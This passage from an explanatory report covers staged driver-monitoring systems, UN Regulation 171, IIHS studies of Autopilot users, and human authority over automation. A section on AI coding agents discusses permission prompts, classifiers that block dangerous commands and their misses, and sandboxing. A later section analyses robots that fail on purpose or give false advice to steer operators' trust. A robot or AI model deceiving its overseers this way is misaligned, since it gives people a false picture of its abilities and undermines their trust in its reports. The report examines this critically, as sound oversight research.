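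Such an experiment could give users a warning, a correction, both or neither after a flawed answer, with independent experts judging the answers. It would also need later flawed answers that nobody corrects. A correction fixes the current mistake, but if it also raises the user's trust, as it may have done in half of the over-trust cases here, the user could be more likely to accept the next mistake. A warning that tells the user what to check may help them catch the next mistake, though it leaves the current one in place.

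## What happens when systems warn first and act later?

In staged intervention, a system warns the operator first and acts only if the operator doesn't respond. In the earlier braking example, warning first worked about as well as braking at once, provided that the delay rarely made the braking too late. But that calculation treated each emergency separately. A driver who meets the same sequence every day learns how it works, and may start responding only just in time to prevent the next stage.

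### Three layers of support

Inagaki describes a driver assistance system with three layers. The first helps the driver notice and understand the traffic. The second compares the driver's behaviour with the traffic and gives an alert or warning if the two don't match. The third takes a safety action by itself if the mismatch continues or if too little time is left for the driver to respond.

Suppose a driver is using adaptive cruise control to follow the car ahead and has both feet on the floor. Pressure sensors in the seat can detect this posture. If another car is about to cut in, the system could point out that car, then warn the driver to get ready to brake, and finally apply the brakes if the car ahead slows sharply.

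The system can also skip a layer. If a very fast car is approaching in the next lane, a warning may come too late to prevent a dangerous lane change, so the system may have to stiffen the steering wheel immediately.

A system can also prepare to act without telling the driver. A driver who keeps checking the side mirror for a gap is probably paying less attention to the car ahead, so the system readies the emergency brake. If the car ahead slows sharply, the system brakes without waiting for the driver. Otherwise it returns to standby and the driver notices nothing. A wrong guess about the driver's attention does little harm, because the system brakes only if there is a hazard.

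Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes a system that matches its support to the urgency of the situation. In calm traffic, it makes drivers aware of their own state. When a hazard is developing, it reminds them what to do and prepares to intervene, and in an emergency it acts.

The urgency also limits which signals are useful. One of Itoh's methods used the pulse at the ear to detect when a driver was doing mental arithmetic. In two experiments with one participant, it detected 65% and 74% of the time the driver spent distracted, but it took about 30 seconds to detect half of the episodes. That might be fast enough for a reminder on an empty road, but not for an emergency.

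### What a designer has to decide

The designer has to choose a trigger, such as hands off the wheel or eyes off the road, and how long to wait before the first warning. A shorter delay catches lapses earlier but produces more needless warnings.

Each extra warning gives the driver another chance to respond before the system acts, but it also delays the action. Warnings usually start mildly, to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. A driver who is looking elsewhere won't see a visual message, so later stages add sound or vibration.

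The designer also decides what the driver must do to cancel the sequence. If a small movement is enough, the driver can easily dismiss a needless warning, but the movement doesn't show that they are paying attention. Finally, the system can explain why it acted or just announce the result. An unexplained action may surprise the driver, as it did in the simulator experiments with blocked steering, and the driver may not learn what to do differently.

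### From a reminder to a stop

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets vehicle rules that many countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. According to its introduction, the better the system, the more likely drivers are to trust it to work every time and to supervise it less.

Under the regulation, the car monitors the driver's hands and eyes, and responds if either is away from the driving for too long. It doesn't have to measure trust. This avoids much of the difficulty of detecting over-trust, because the driver has to supervise however well the car is performing. But it means the car can't distinguish a driver who trusts it too much from one who is tired or distracted.

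The table shows the latest times that the original 2024 text allows at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from when the driver's hands leave the wheel or their eyes leave the road.

| Stage | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 15 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Instruction to take over the driving | Not required | 13 seconds |
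| Car begins a safe stop | 25 seconds | 18 seconds |

The car may delay the first hands-on request by up to five more seconds if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. That could delay the start of the stop to 30 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 500 metres in 18 seconds and about 830 metres in 30. These times are upper limits, and the manufacturer can make the sequence faster or skip stages.

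A hands-on request ends when the driver puts a hand back on the wheel. An eyes-on request ends when the driver has looked back at the road for long enough, which must be at least 0.2 seconds. Manufacturers also have to address repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road or repeating the request immediately.

If the driver still doesn't respond, the car comes to a safe stop. Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous, so a car that can propose and carry out lane changes must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway when that is safe. If prolonged inattention leads to more than one such response, the manufacturer must ensure that the driver is locked out of the system until they next restart the car.

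The driver can override the system throughout. Overriding the steering must never take more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift five kilograms.

### What drivers learn in a month

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examines how drivers respond to a staged system over time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, funded the study. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot system steered and controlled the speed, and cameras recorded the drivers.

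Autopilot used a sensor to measure turning force on the steering wheel. If the force was too low, the screen showed a small icon, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

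The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. They ended 98% of the reminders at the first, silent stage. The rates in the table are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and the lockout figures are counts.

| Week | Reminders that stayed at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
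|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Escalated reminders fell by 64%, but first-stage reminders rose by 26%. In the seconds around these reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. The shares of time they spent looking away from the road and on activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. After a reminder ended, drivers who let go of the wheel again did so about a second sooner.

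Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the sequence and found periods when they could do other things. First-stage reminders got about 0.4 seconds shorter between week 1 and week 4, but in both weeks drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back. The number of reminders multiplied by their average length comes to about 990 seconds per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 1,040 in week 4. Drivers therefore got better at preventing escalation but spent no less time with a reminder active.

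### When the monitor measures the wrong thing

About half of the first-stage reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. The sensor detected turning force rather than touch, so it could not always distinguish a driver who was holding the wheel still from one who had let go.

This makes the rise in reminders harder to interpret. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the reminders in week 1, but only 43% in week 4. Combining these shares with the rates in the table suggests that reminders to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, while reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from about 50 to 190. Drivers apparently learned what the sensor needed, which reduced needless reminders, but also let go of the wheel much more often. The total rate rose by only a quarter because the first change partly offset the second.

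The same weakness affects the lockouts. The cameras showed the driver's hands clearly in nine of the 16 lockouts, and in eight of those nine, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder began. So the sequence often began with a reminder that the driver could reasonably have thought was wrong. These drivers may still have been inattentive, since they then ignored several warnings.

### Do lockouts work?

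Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that slowing the car and locking the driver out deter serious misuse, including by people who misuse the system repeatedly.

The evidence is weaker than the fall suggests. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, three others had the remaining four, and ten drivers had none. No comparison group received warnings without lockouts, so drivers might have learned to respond sooner from the tones alone. The car also slowed down and locked the driver out in the same stage, so the study can't show which of the two mattered.

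Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them only two seconds later. The on-screen message said automatic steering was unavailable for the rest of the drive, but not why. Mueller and colleagues suggest that drivers may not have seen the message or understood it. If so, the lockout still kept inattentive drivers from using the system, but they may have learned less from it than they would have from a clear explanation.

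They also suggest starting the warnings earlier, escalating them faster, and adapting the sequence to each driver. For example, a driver who has already had several reminders on a trip might get a tone straight away. This would shorten the periods that drivers learned to use, but nobody has tested it here, and with this sensor it would also penalise people who were holding the wheel without moving it.

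### Other evidence from the road

Like the Autopilot study, an earlier IIHS study found that attention falls with practice, according to CleanTechnica's *IIHS* (2020). At first, drivers with adaptive cruise control alone and drivers who also had automatic steering paid equal attention to the road. After a month, drivers using automatic steering were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

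*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) followed up that work. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes the results for 29 people, in three groups, who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the car's Pilot Assist system on than without it. In two groups, this became more common in the second half of the month. The third group was distracted for more than 30% of the time with the system on throughout the month.

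The third group had a newer version of the attention reminders, but the researchers had also started recruiting people who drove more on motorways. They could not say whether the software caused the difference between the groups, so the difference does not show that the update failed.

IIHS suggests that drivers in the first two groups became bolder or more complacent, which is reasonable but infers an attitude from behaviour. The Autopilot study didn't measure trust either. It recorded hands, gaze and activities only in the seconds around a reminder, so it doesn't show how attentive drivers were over a whole trip. It also doesn't show whether their crash risk changed. Long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones could make driving safer. But IIHS points out that if short lapses become frequent enough, the attention between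 them has little value.

### What safety ratings reward

IIHS first rated these safeguards in March 2024, and most were rated poor. Of 14 systems, only the Lexus LS's was rated acceptable and two were rated marginal, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many cars didn't adequately check whether the driver was watching the road or ready to take control, and that many gave reminders too late or not forcefully enough.

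Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, changed its tests for 2026. To get the highest rating, a car must continuously track the driver's eyes and head and adjust the sensitivity of its assistance systems to match. For example, it could warn of a collision earlier when the driver is looking away. This is close to Inagaki's idea of getting ready before a hazard appears, because the driver's inattention changes how soon the car responds.

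Cars also earn credit if they can stop safely when the driver becomes unresponsive. Under an early draft, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a car could either stop completely or slow to below 10 km/h, as long as it kept its lane and its distance from the traffic ahead. The draft gave 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement to monitoring and the other five to the design of the controls.

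Both programmes give manufacturers a reason to replace steering sensors with cameras, which should reduce reminders to people who are already holding the wheel. But they assess how the car responds to an inattentive driver, not how drivers behave after using the car for a month.

### Watching the eyes instead of the hands

UNECE has since amended Regulation 171 so that drivers can sometimes take their hands off the wheel. The first set of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises them as allowing approved cars to start manoeuvres themselves, to skip hands-on requests, or both. Where a car may skip those requests, the hands column in the earlier table no longer applies and the car depends mainly on watching the driver's eyes.

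UNECE members adopted a second set in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The proposal extends manoeuvres that the car starts itself to roads other than motorways and to periods without hands-on requests, and it strengthens the monitoring of inattentive drivers (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026).

When a UNECE working group discussed this second set in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and wasn't meant to correct safety problems. The chair said the working group would welcome safety data from any country. Norway supported better monitoring but worried that the changes would bring these systems too close to full automation, in which the driver doesn't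 have to supervise.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, objects more strongly. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) argues that a driver who is looking at the road may not be ready to take over, and that current eye tracking can't detect whether they are thinking about something else. The regulation's original text also states that monitoring systems can't directly assess this kind of inattention.

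Itoh's experiments show why it is difficult. When drivers did mental arithmetic, some made more short glances and others made fewer, so detection depended on first identifying the type of driver. For four drivers whose type was already known, the software detected 77% of the periods with arithmetic and gave a false alarm in 11% of those without. If a driver were distracted in one period out of ten, more than half of the alarms would still be false. Cameras have improved since 2008, but a car that acted on signals this weak would often stop for no reason. A reminder is more suitable, though drivers might start to ignore reminders that were so often wrong.

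ETSC also points out that no EU agency collects reports of crashes involving these systems, while manufacturers in the United States must report them. Without such records, it will be hard to tell in Europe whether monitoring drivers' eyes works as well as requiring hands on the wheel.

### Permission requests for AI agents

An AI coding agent can ask for permission before it runs a command. Unlike a car's attention reminder, which appears when the driver seems inattentive, this request appears whether or not the user is paying attention. If the user approves without reading, there is no later stage unless the developer adds one.

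In Anthropic's test with commands known to be dangerous, people missed most of them and did worse as a session went on. This is stronger evidence of poor supervision than the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code, described earlier, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Approving is the least a user can do to keep the work moving, as a slight turn of the wheel is for a driver.

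An automatic check can either warn the user about a suspicious command or block it. In the same test, Anthropic's classifier identified 89% of the dangerous commands. Suppose it had only warned the user, and the user refused 17% of the dangerous commands it flagged. That is about the share that people in the test caught early in a session. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, the user would stop about 150, while a classifier that blocked them would stop 890. Even a user who refused half of the flagged commands would stop only 445.

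Warnings might do better than this if they were rare enough for people to read each one. But the comparison suggests that it can make sense for coding agents to reverse the usual order, blocking a command first and asking the user afterwards. Stopping a car in traffic is dangerous, while blocking a command usually causes only a short delay, and the user can still approve it.

Blocking works only as well as the classifier. In the stress test on software operations, the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. It also raised many false alarms, and a user who had to review them all could soon go back to approving requests without reading them.

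Developers can also run the agent in a restricted environment, where it can reach only certain files and websites. The agent then needs fewer permissions, and careless approval can do less damage. This protection doesn't depend on detecting a dangerous command or an inattentive user. However, the agent can still do harm within these limits, for example by deleting files it has permission to edit.

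The system could also force the operator to pause. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, forced pauses helped people whose trust was high, but each decision in those experiments mattered about equally. A ten-second pause at each of 50 permission requests would add more than eight minutes to a session, mostly to check harmless commands, so pauses would suit a few high-risk actions better than every request.

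Experienced users of Claude Code rely more on automatic approval and interrupt slightly more often, but the usage figures don't measure trust or show whether this kind of supervision catches more mistakes. To learn whether it does, a developer would need to count how many interruptions prevented a harmful action and how many harmful actions went ahead uninterrupted.

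## May automation act, or shape trust, without the operator's consent?

A car that stops itself when the driver ignores its warnings may prevent a crash, but whether it should have the authority to stop without the driver's consent is a separate question. A long-standing view in aviation and road law is that the human must keep final authority over the automation.

### The case for human final authority

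In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA guide to cockpit design, Billings (1991) listed accountability, subordination and predictability among the attributes of human-centred automation. As Inagaki summarises it, Billings and others hold that humans must be in command because they bear the ultimate responsibility for safety. Similarly, under Article 13 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, every driver must "in all circumstances have his vehicle under control".

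The argument from responsibility has a basis in law. US aviation rules hold the pilot in command responsible for a flight's outcome no matter how much automation is used, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*. If the automation can act against the pilot's wishes, the pilot may have to answer for something they tried to prevent.

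The operator may also have information that the automation lacks. Billings describes accidents in which automation worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances, such as the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore.

Human authority also makes automation easier to predict, because operators who start every change know what has changed. Billings notes that automation on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 inferred the pilots' intentions at some stages of flight and adjusted aircraft and engine settings to match. If such an inference is wrong, the pilots have to work out what it was before they can correct it.

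Leaving the decision to the operator can work well. Ground proximity warning systems, which came into use on airliners in 1975, alert pilots but don't steer the aircraft away. Billings reports that accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground fell sharply after that. There was some evidence that near misses had replaced these accidents, as one would expect if pilots were responding to the warnings.

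### When the operator has no time to decide

Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context. For example, a driver who notices too late that the car in front is braking has authority but can't use it. They also use responsibility as an argument against always giving the operator final authority, since it may be unwise to blame operators for an accident that left them no time to act just because they held all the authority.

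Someone could accept the equations and still object to being overruled. The argument also works only if the operator would have wanted the action, which is more plausible for automatic braking than for a blocked lane change.

Lack of time also does not justify every response to over-trust. A person who trusts the table-clearing robot too much can learn how well it has handled glasses long before it reaches for one. The case for acting without consent is strongest when a message has failed or would come too late.

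### Actions that the operator can override

Soft protection is a compromise in which the automation acts first but the operator can take back control. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that an override could also limit the harm from mistaken automatic braking. Inagaki is more cautious, writing that soft protection gives the driver only "a slight chance" to act as the final authority. An override protects the operator's authority least in emergencies, when the case for automatic action is strongest. The driver has to notice the action, judge it wrong and respond, and Inagaki doubts that anyone could do this in the few seconds that emergency braking lasts.

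Under the guidelines of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which began in 1991, driver assistance should follow the driver's intent and let the driver override it. Soft protection against a lane change can be overridden, so it meets the second guideline, but it is hard to reconcile with the first unless "intent" means the driver's wish to arrive safely.

Billings describes aircraft whose electronic flight controls prevent pilots from flying outside predetermined limits. Pilots can learn these hard limits before they fly. Operators would find it much harder to anticipate a block that depends on software's running estimate of their trust.

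### Who should choose the level of automation?

Outside emergencies, the dispute is about whether the operator or the machine should decide how much to automate. Operators who choose for themselves keep their authority and know which mode they are in, but their choice depends on trust that may be miscalibrated. Someone who over-trusts the automation sees no reason to ask for less of it, and someone who under-trusts it won't ask for more. A machine can correct for this only if its estimates are right.

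The experiments described earlier mostly favour letting operators choose. The Army aviators understood the situation better when they approved each handoff, and frequent switching seemed to do less harm when participants controlled it. But neither experiment selected people known to trust automation too much or too little, and operator choice should work worst for them. The manual periods improved fault detection without participants having to ask for them. A fixed schedule worked about as well as an adaptive one, so operators could agree to such periods in advance.

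Operators could also agree in advance to the conditions under which the machine may act. Inagaki and Sheridan think it almost impossible to satisfy all drivers with a single alarm threshold, because drivers differ in skill and in how they perceive risk. It would help to let each driver set the threshold, as users of Horvitz's email program could. An over-trusting driver might set it too high, so a regulator or employer may still need to limit the range of settings.

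### What the road traffic convention now allows

Inagaki and Sheridan, who cited the convention as amended in 2006, reasoned that automatic braking is not permissible if the driver must always be in control. Later amendments have largely removed this conflict. Under the current text, in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (1968), a system that influences driving is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets international vehicle rules or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

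The convention therefore doesn't always require an override, but the vehicle rules may, as UN Regulation 171 does for cars that steer under supervision.

A further amendment, Article 34bis, took effect on 14 July 2022, according to Overheid.nl's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021). It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical rules and with national law on its operation. This applies only in the country whose rules the system meets.

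The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021) defines an automated driving system as one that controls the vehicle "on a sustained basis", including monitoring the road. Emergency braking doesn't qualify because it is too brief, and a car whose driver has to watch the road doesn't qualify because it doesn't do all the monitoring itself. Both still depend on the earlier amendment.

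In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum approved a regulation for automated driving systems. UN News (2026) reports that the systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. For these vehicles, a performance standard replaces supervision by a driver. A UN expert group, which met in December 2025, is drafting a separate legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic (United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025)).

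### What the operator is led to believe

A system can also influence the operator's decisions without taking any control, by changing how much they trust it. The table lists four ways to do this and the belief each one encourages.

| Intervention | What the operator is led to believe | Is the belief accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest cue | This choice deserves a second look | Yes, if the system has judged the situation correctly |
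| One-sided explanation | These are the reasons that matter | Only partly, because reasons on the other side are missing |
| Easy tasks first | The robot is capable | Yes for the easy tasks, but perhaps not for harder ones |
| Deliberate failure | The robot can't do this task | No |

One test of honesty is whether the intervention would still work if the operator knew its purpose. A cue easily passes this test. Starting with easy tasks can pass too, since a robot could announce that it will move the bottles first so that the person can see how it performs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with people, the robot could lift everything, so the trust it gained was justified. If it usually broke glasses, succeeding with the bottles first would encourage people to believe, wrongly, that it could handle the glasses.

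Whether one-sided explanations pass the test depends on how the system presents them. Srinivasan and Thomason's supporting explanations gave reasons for the AI's answer even when it was wrong. With a label such as "arguments for this answer", users would know that they were reading only one side. A deliberate failure can't pass the test, because a person who knows that the robot dropped a bottle on purpose learns nothing about its ability from the drop.

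### Should a robot ever fail on purpose?

The case for deliberate failure is that it may prevent a worse error, which in Chen and colleagues' simulation was leaving the glass to a robot that would probably break it. People often ignore messages, as many did with the drone's reliability indicator, and may find a failure they see for themselves more convincing. The person would end up with a false belief about how well the robot handles bottles but a more accurate one about how well it handles the glass, and would presumably prefer that the glass not break.

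One objection to deliberate failure is that it wastes effort that an honest warning would save. Even with the reduced rewards for bottles, deliberate failure would be worthwhile only if it made the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in than a warning does.

Deliberate failure also misleads the operator and others about the robot's ability. An engineer who reads the failure log may look for a gripper fault that doesn't exist.

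Discovering that a failure was staged could damage an operator's trust more than an ordinary failure would. Inagaki, drawing on earlier work by Lee and Moray, distinguishes trust in a system's performance from trust in its purpose, meaning the motives behind its behaviour. An ordinary failure mainly affects trust in performance, but an operator who discovers a staged failure has reason to doubt the system's purpose and may then wonder whether later failures are real.

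Suppose deliberate failure makes the person 30 percentage points more likely to step in. Each extra intervention saves 7.8 points on average and the dropped bottles lose 0.9, so the average gain is 0.3 × 7.8 − 0.9, or 1.44 points. If the person has a one-in-five chance of finding out, the deception stops being worthwhile once discovery leads to a loss of more than 7.2 points in later work. That threshold is lower than the nine points lost when a glass breaks.

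The reverse-psychology robot that Guo and colleagues simulated deceives people with false advice, which can be dangerous if the robot has misjudged them. Suppose a person's trust is one-third, so they follow a third of the robot's recommendations, and the next site contains a threat. The table shows how likely they are to wear protective gear. The 70% figure is illustrative.

| What the person does when not following the advice | Robot honestly recommends gear | Robot recommends no gear |
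|---|---|---|
| The opposite | 33% | 67% |
| Uses own judgement, which favours gear 70% of the time | 80% | 47% |

The deception also reduced trust in the robot when it was accurate and should have been trusted more. Trust started at 0.33, and after 15 sites it averaged 0.22 if the robot assumed that people would do the opposite of what it advised, and 0.48 if it assumed that they would use their own judgement. Guo and colleagues warn that this manipulation could eventually lead people to stop using the robot. Their model may understate the damage, because trust in it depends only on whether the advice was right, so simulated people can't discover the manipulation and resent it.

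It would be more honest to get operators' consent beforehand to staging some harmless failures, and to tell them afterwards which ones were staged. Floyd and colleagues' proposed test for over-trust comes closer to this, because it misleads the operator only briefly and then corrects the false belief.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

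- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.

The article requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so it doesn't clearly rule out every automatic action that an operator can't immediately override. Soft protection is easier to reconcile with the article than hard protection. A robot that failed on purpose would be hard to reconcile with it, because the robot would give its overseers a false picture of its capacities.

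The article mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, and doesn't require a system to detect either one. A trust calibration cue could help meet the awareness requirement, but so might a general warning, which often does little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act's focus on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. It also examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce.

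For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires more than awareness, because at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept 4%, but the figure could be close to 20% if both trust the system in the same way.

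As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that keeps using an unchanged system may therefore never have to meet Article 14.

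The same regulation moved machinery, which includes many robots, out of the full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add the high-risk requirements to the EU's machinery rules instead, with an intended date of 2 August 2028.

Software that infers an operator's trust from facial images or skin conductance might count as high-risk under Annex III. The annex includes emotion recognition, so the classification may depend on whether trust is treated as an emotion.
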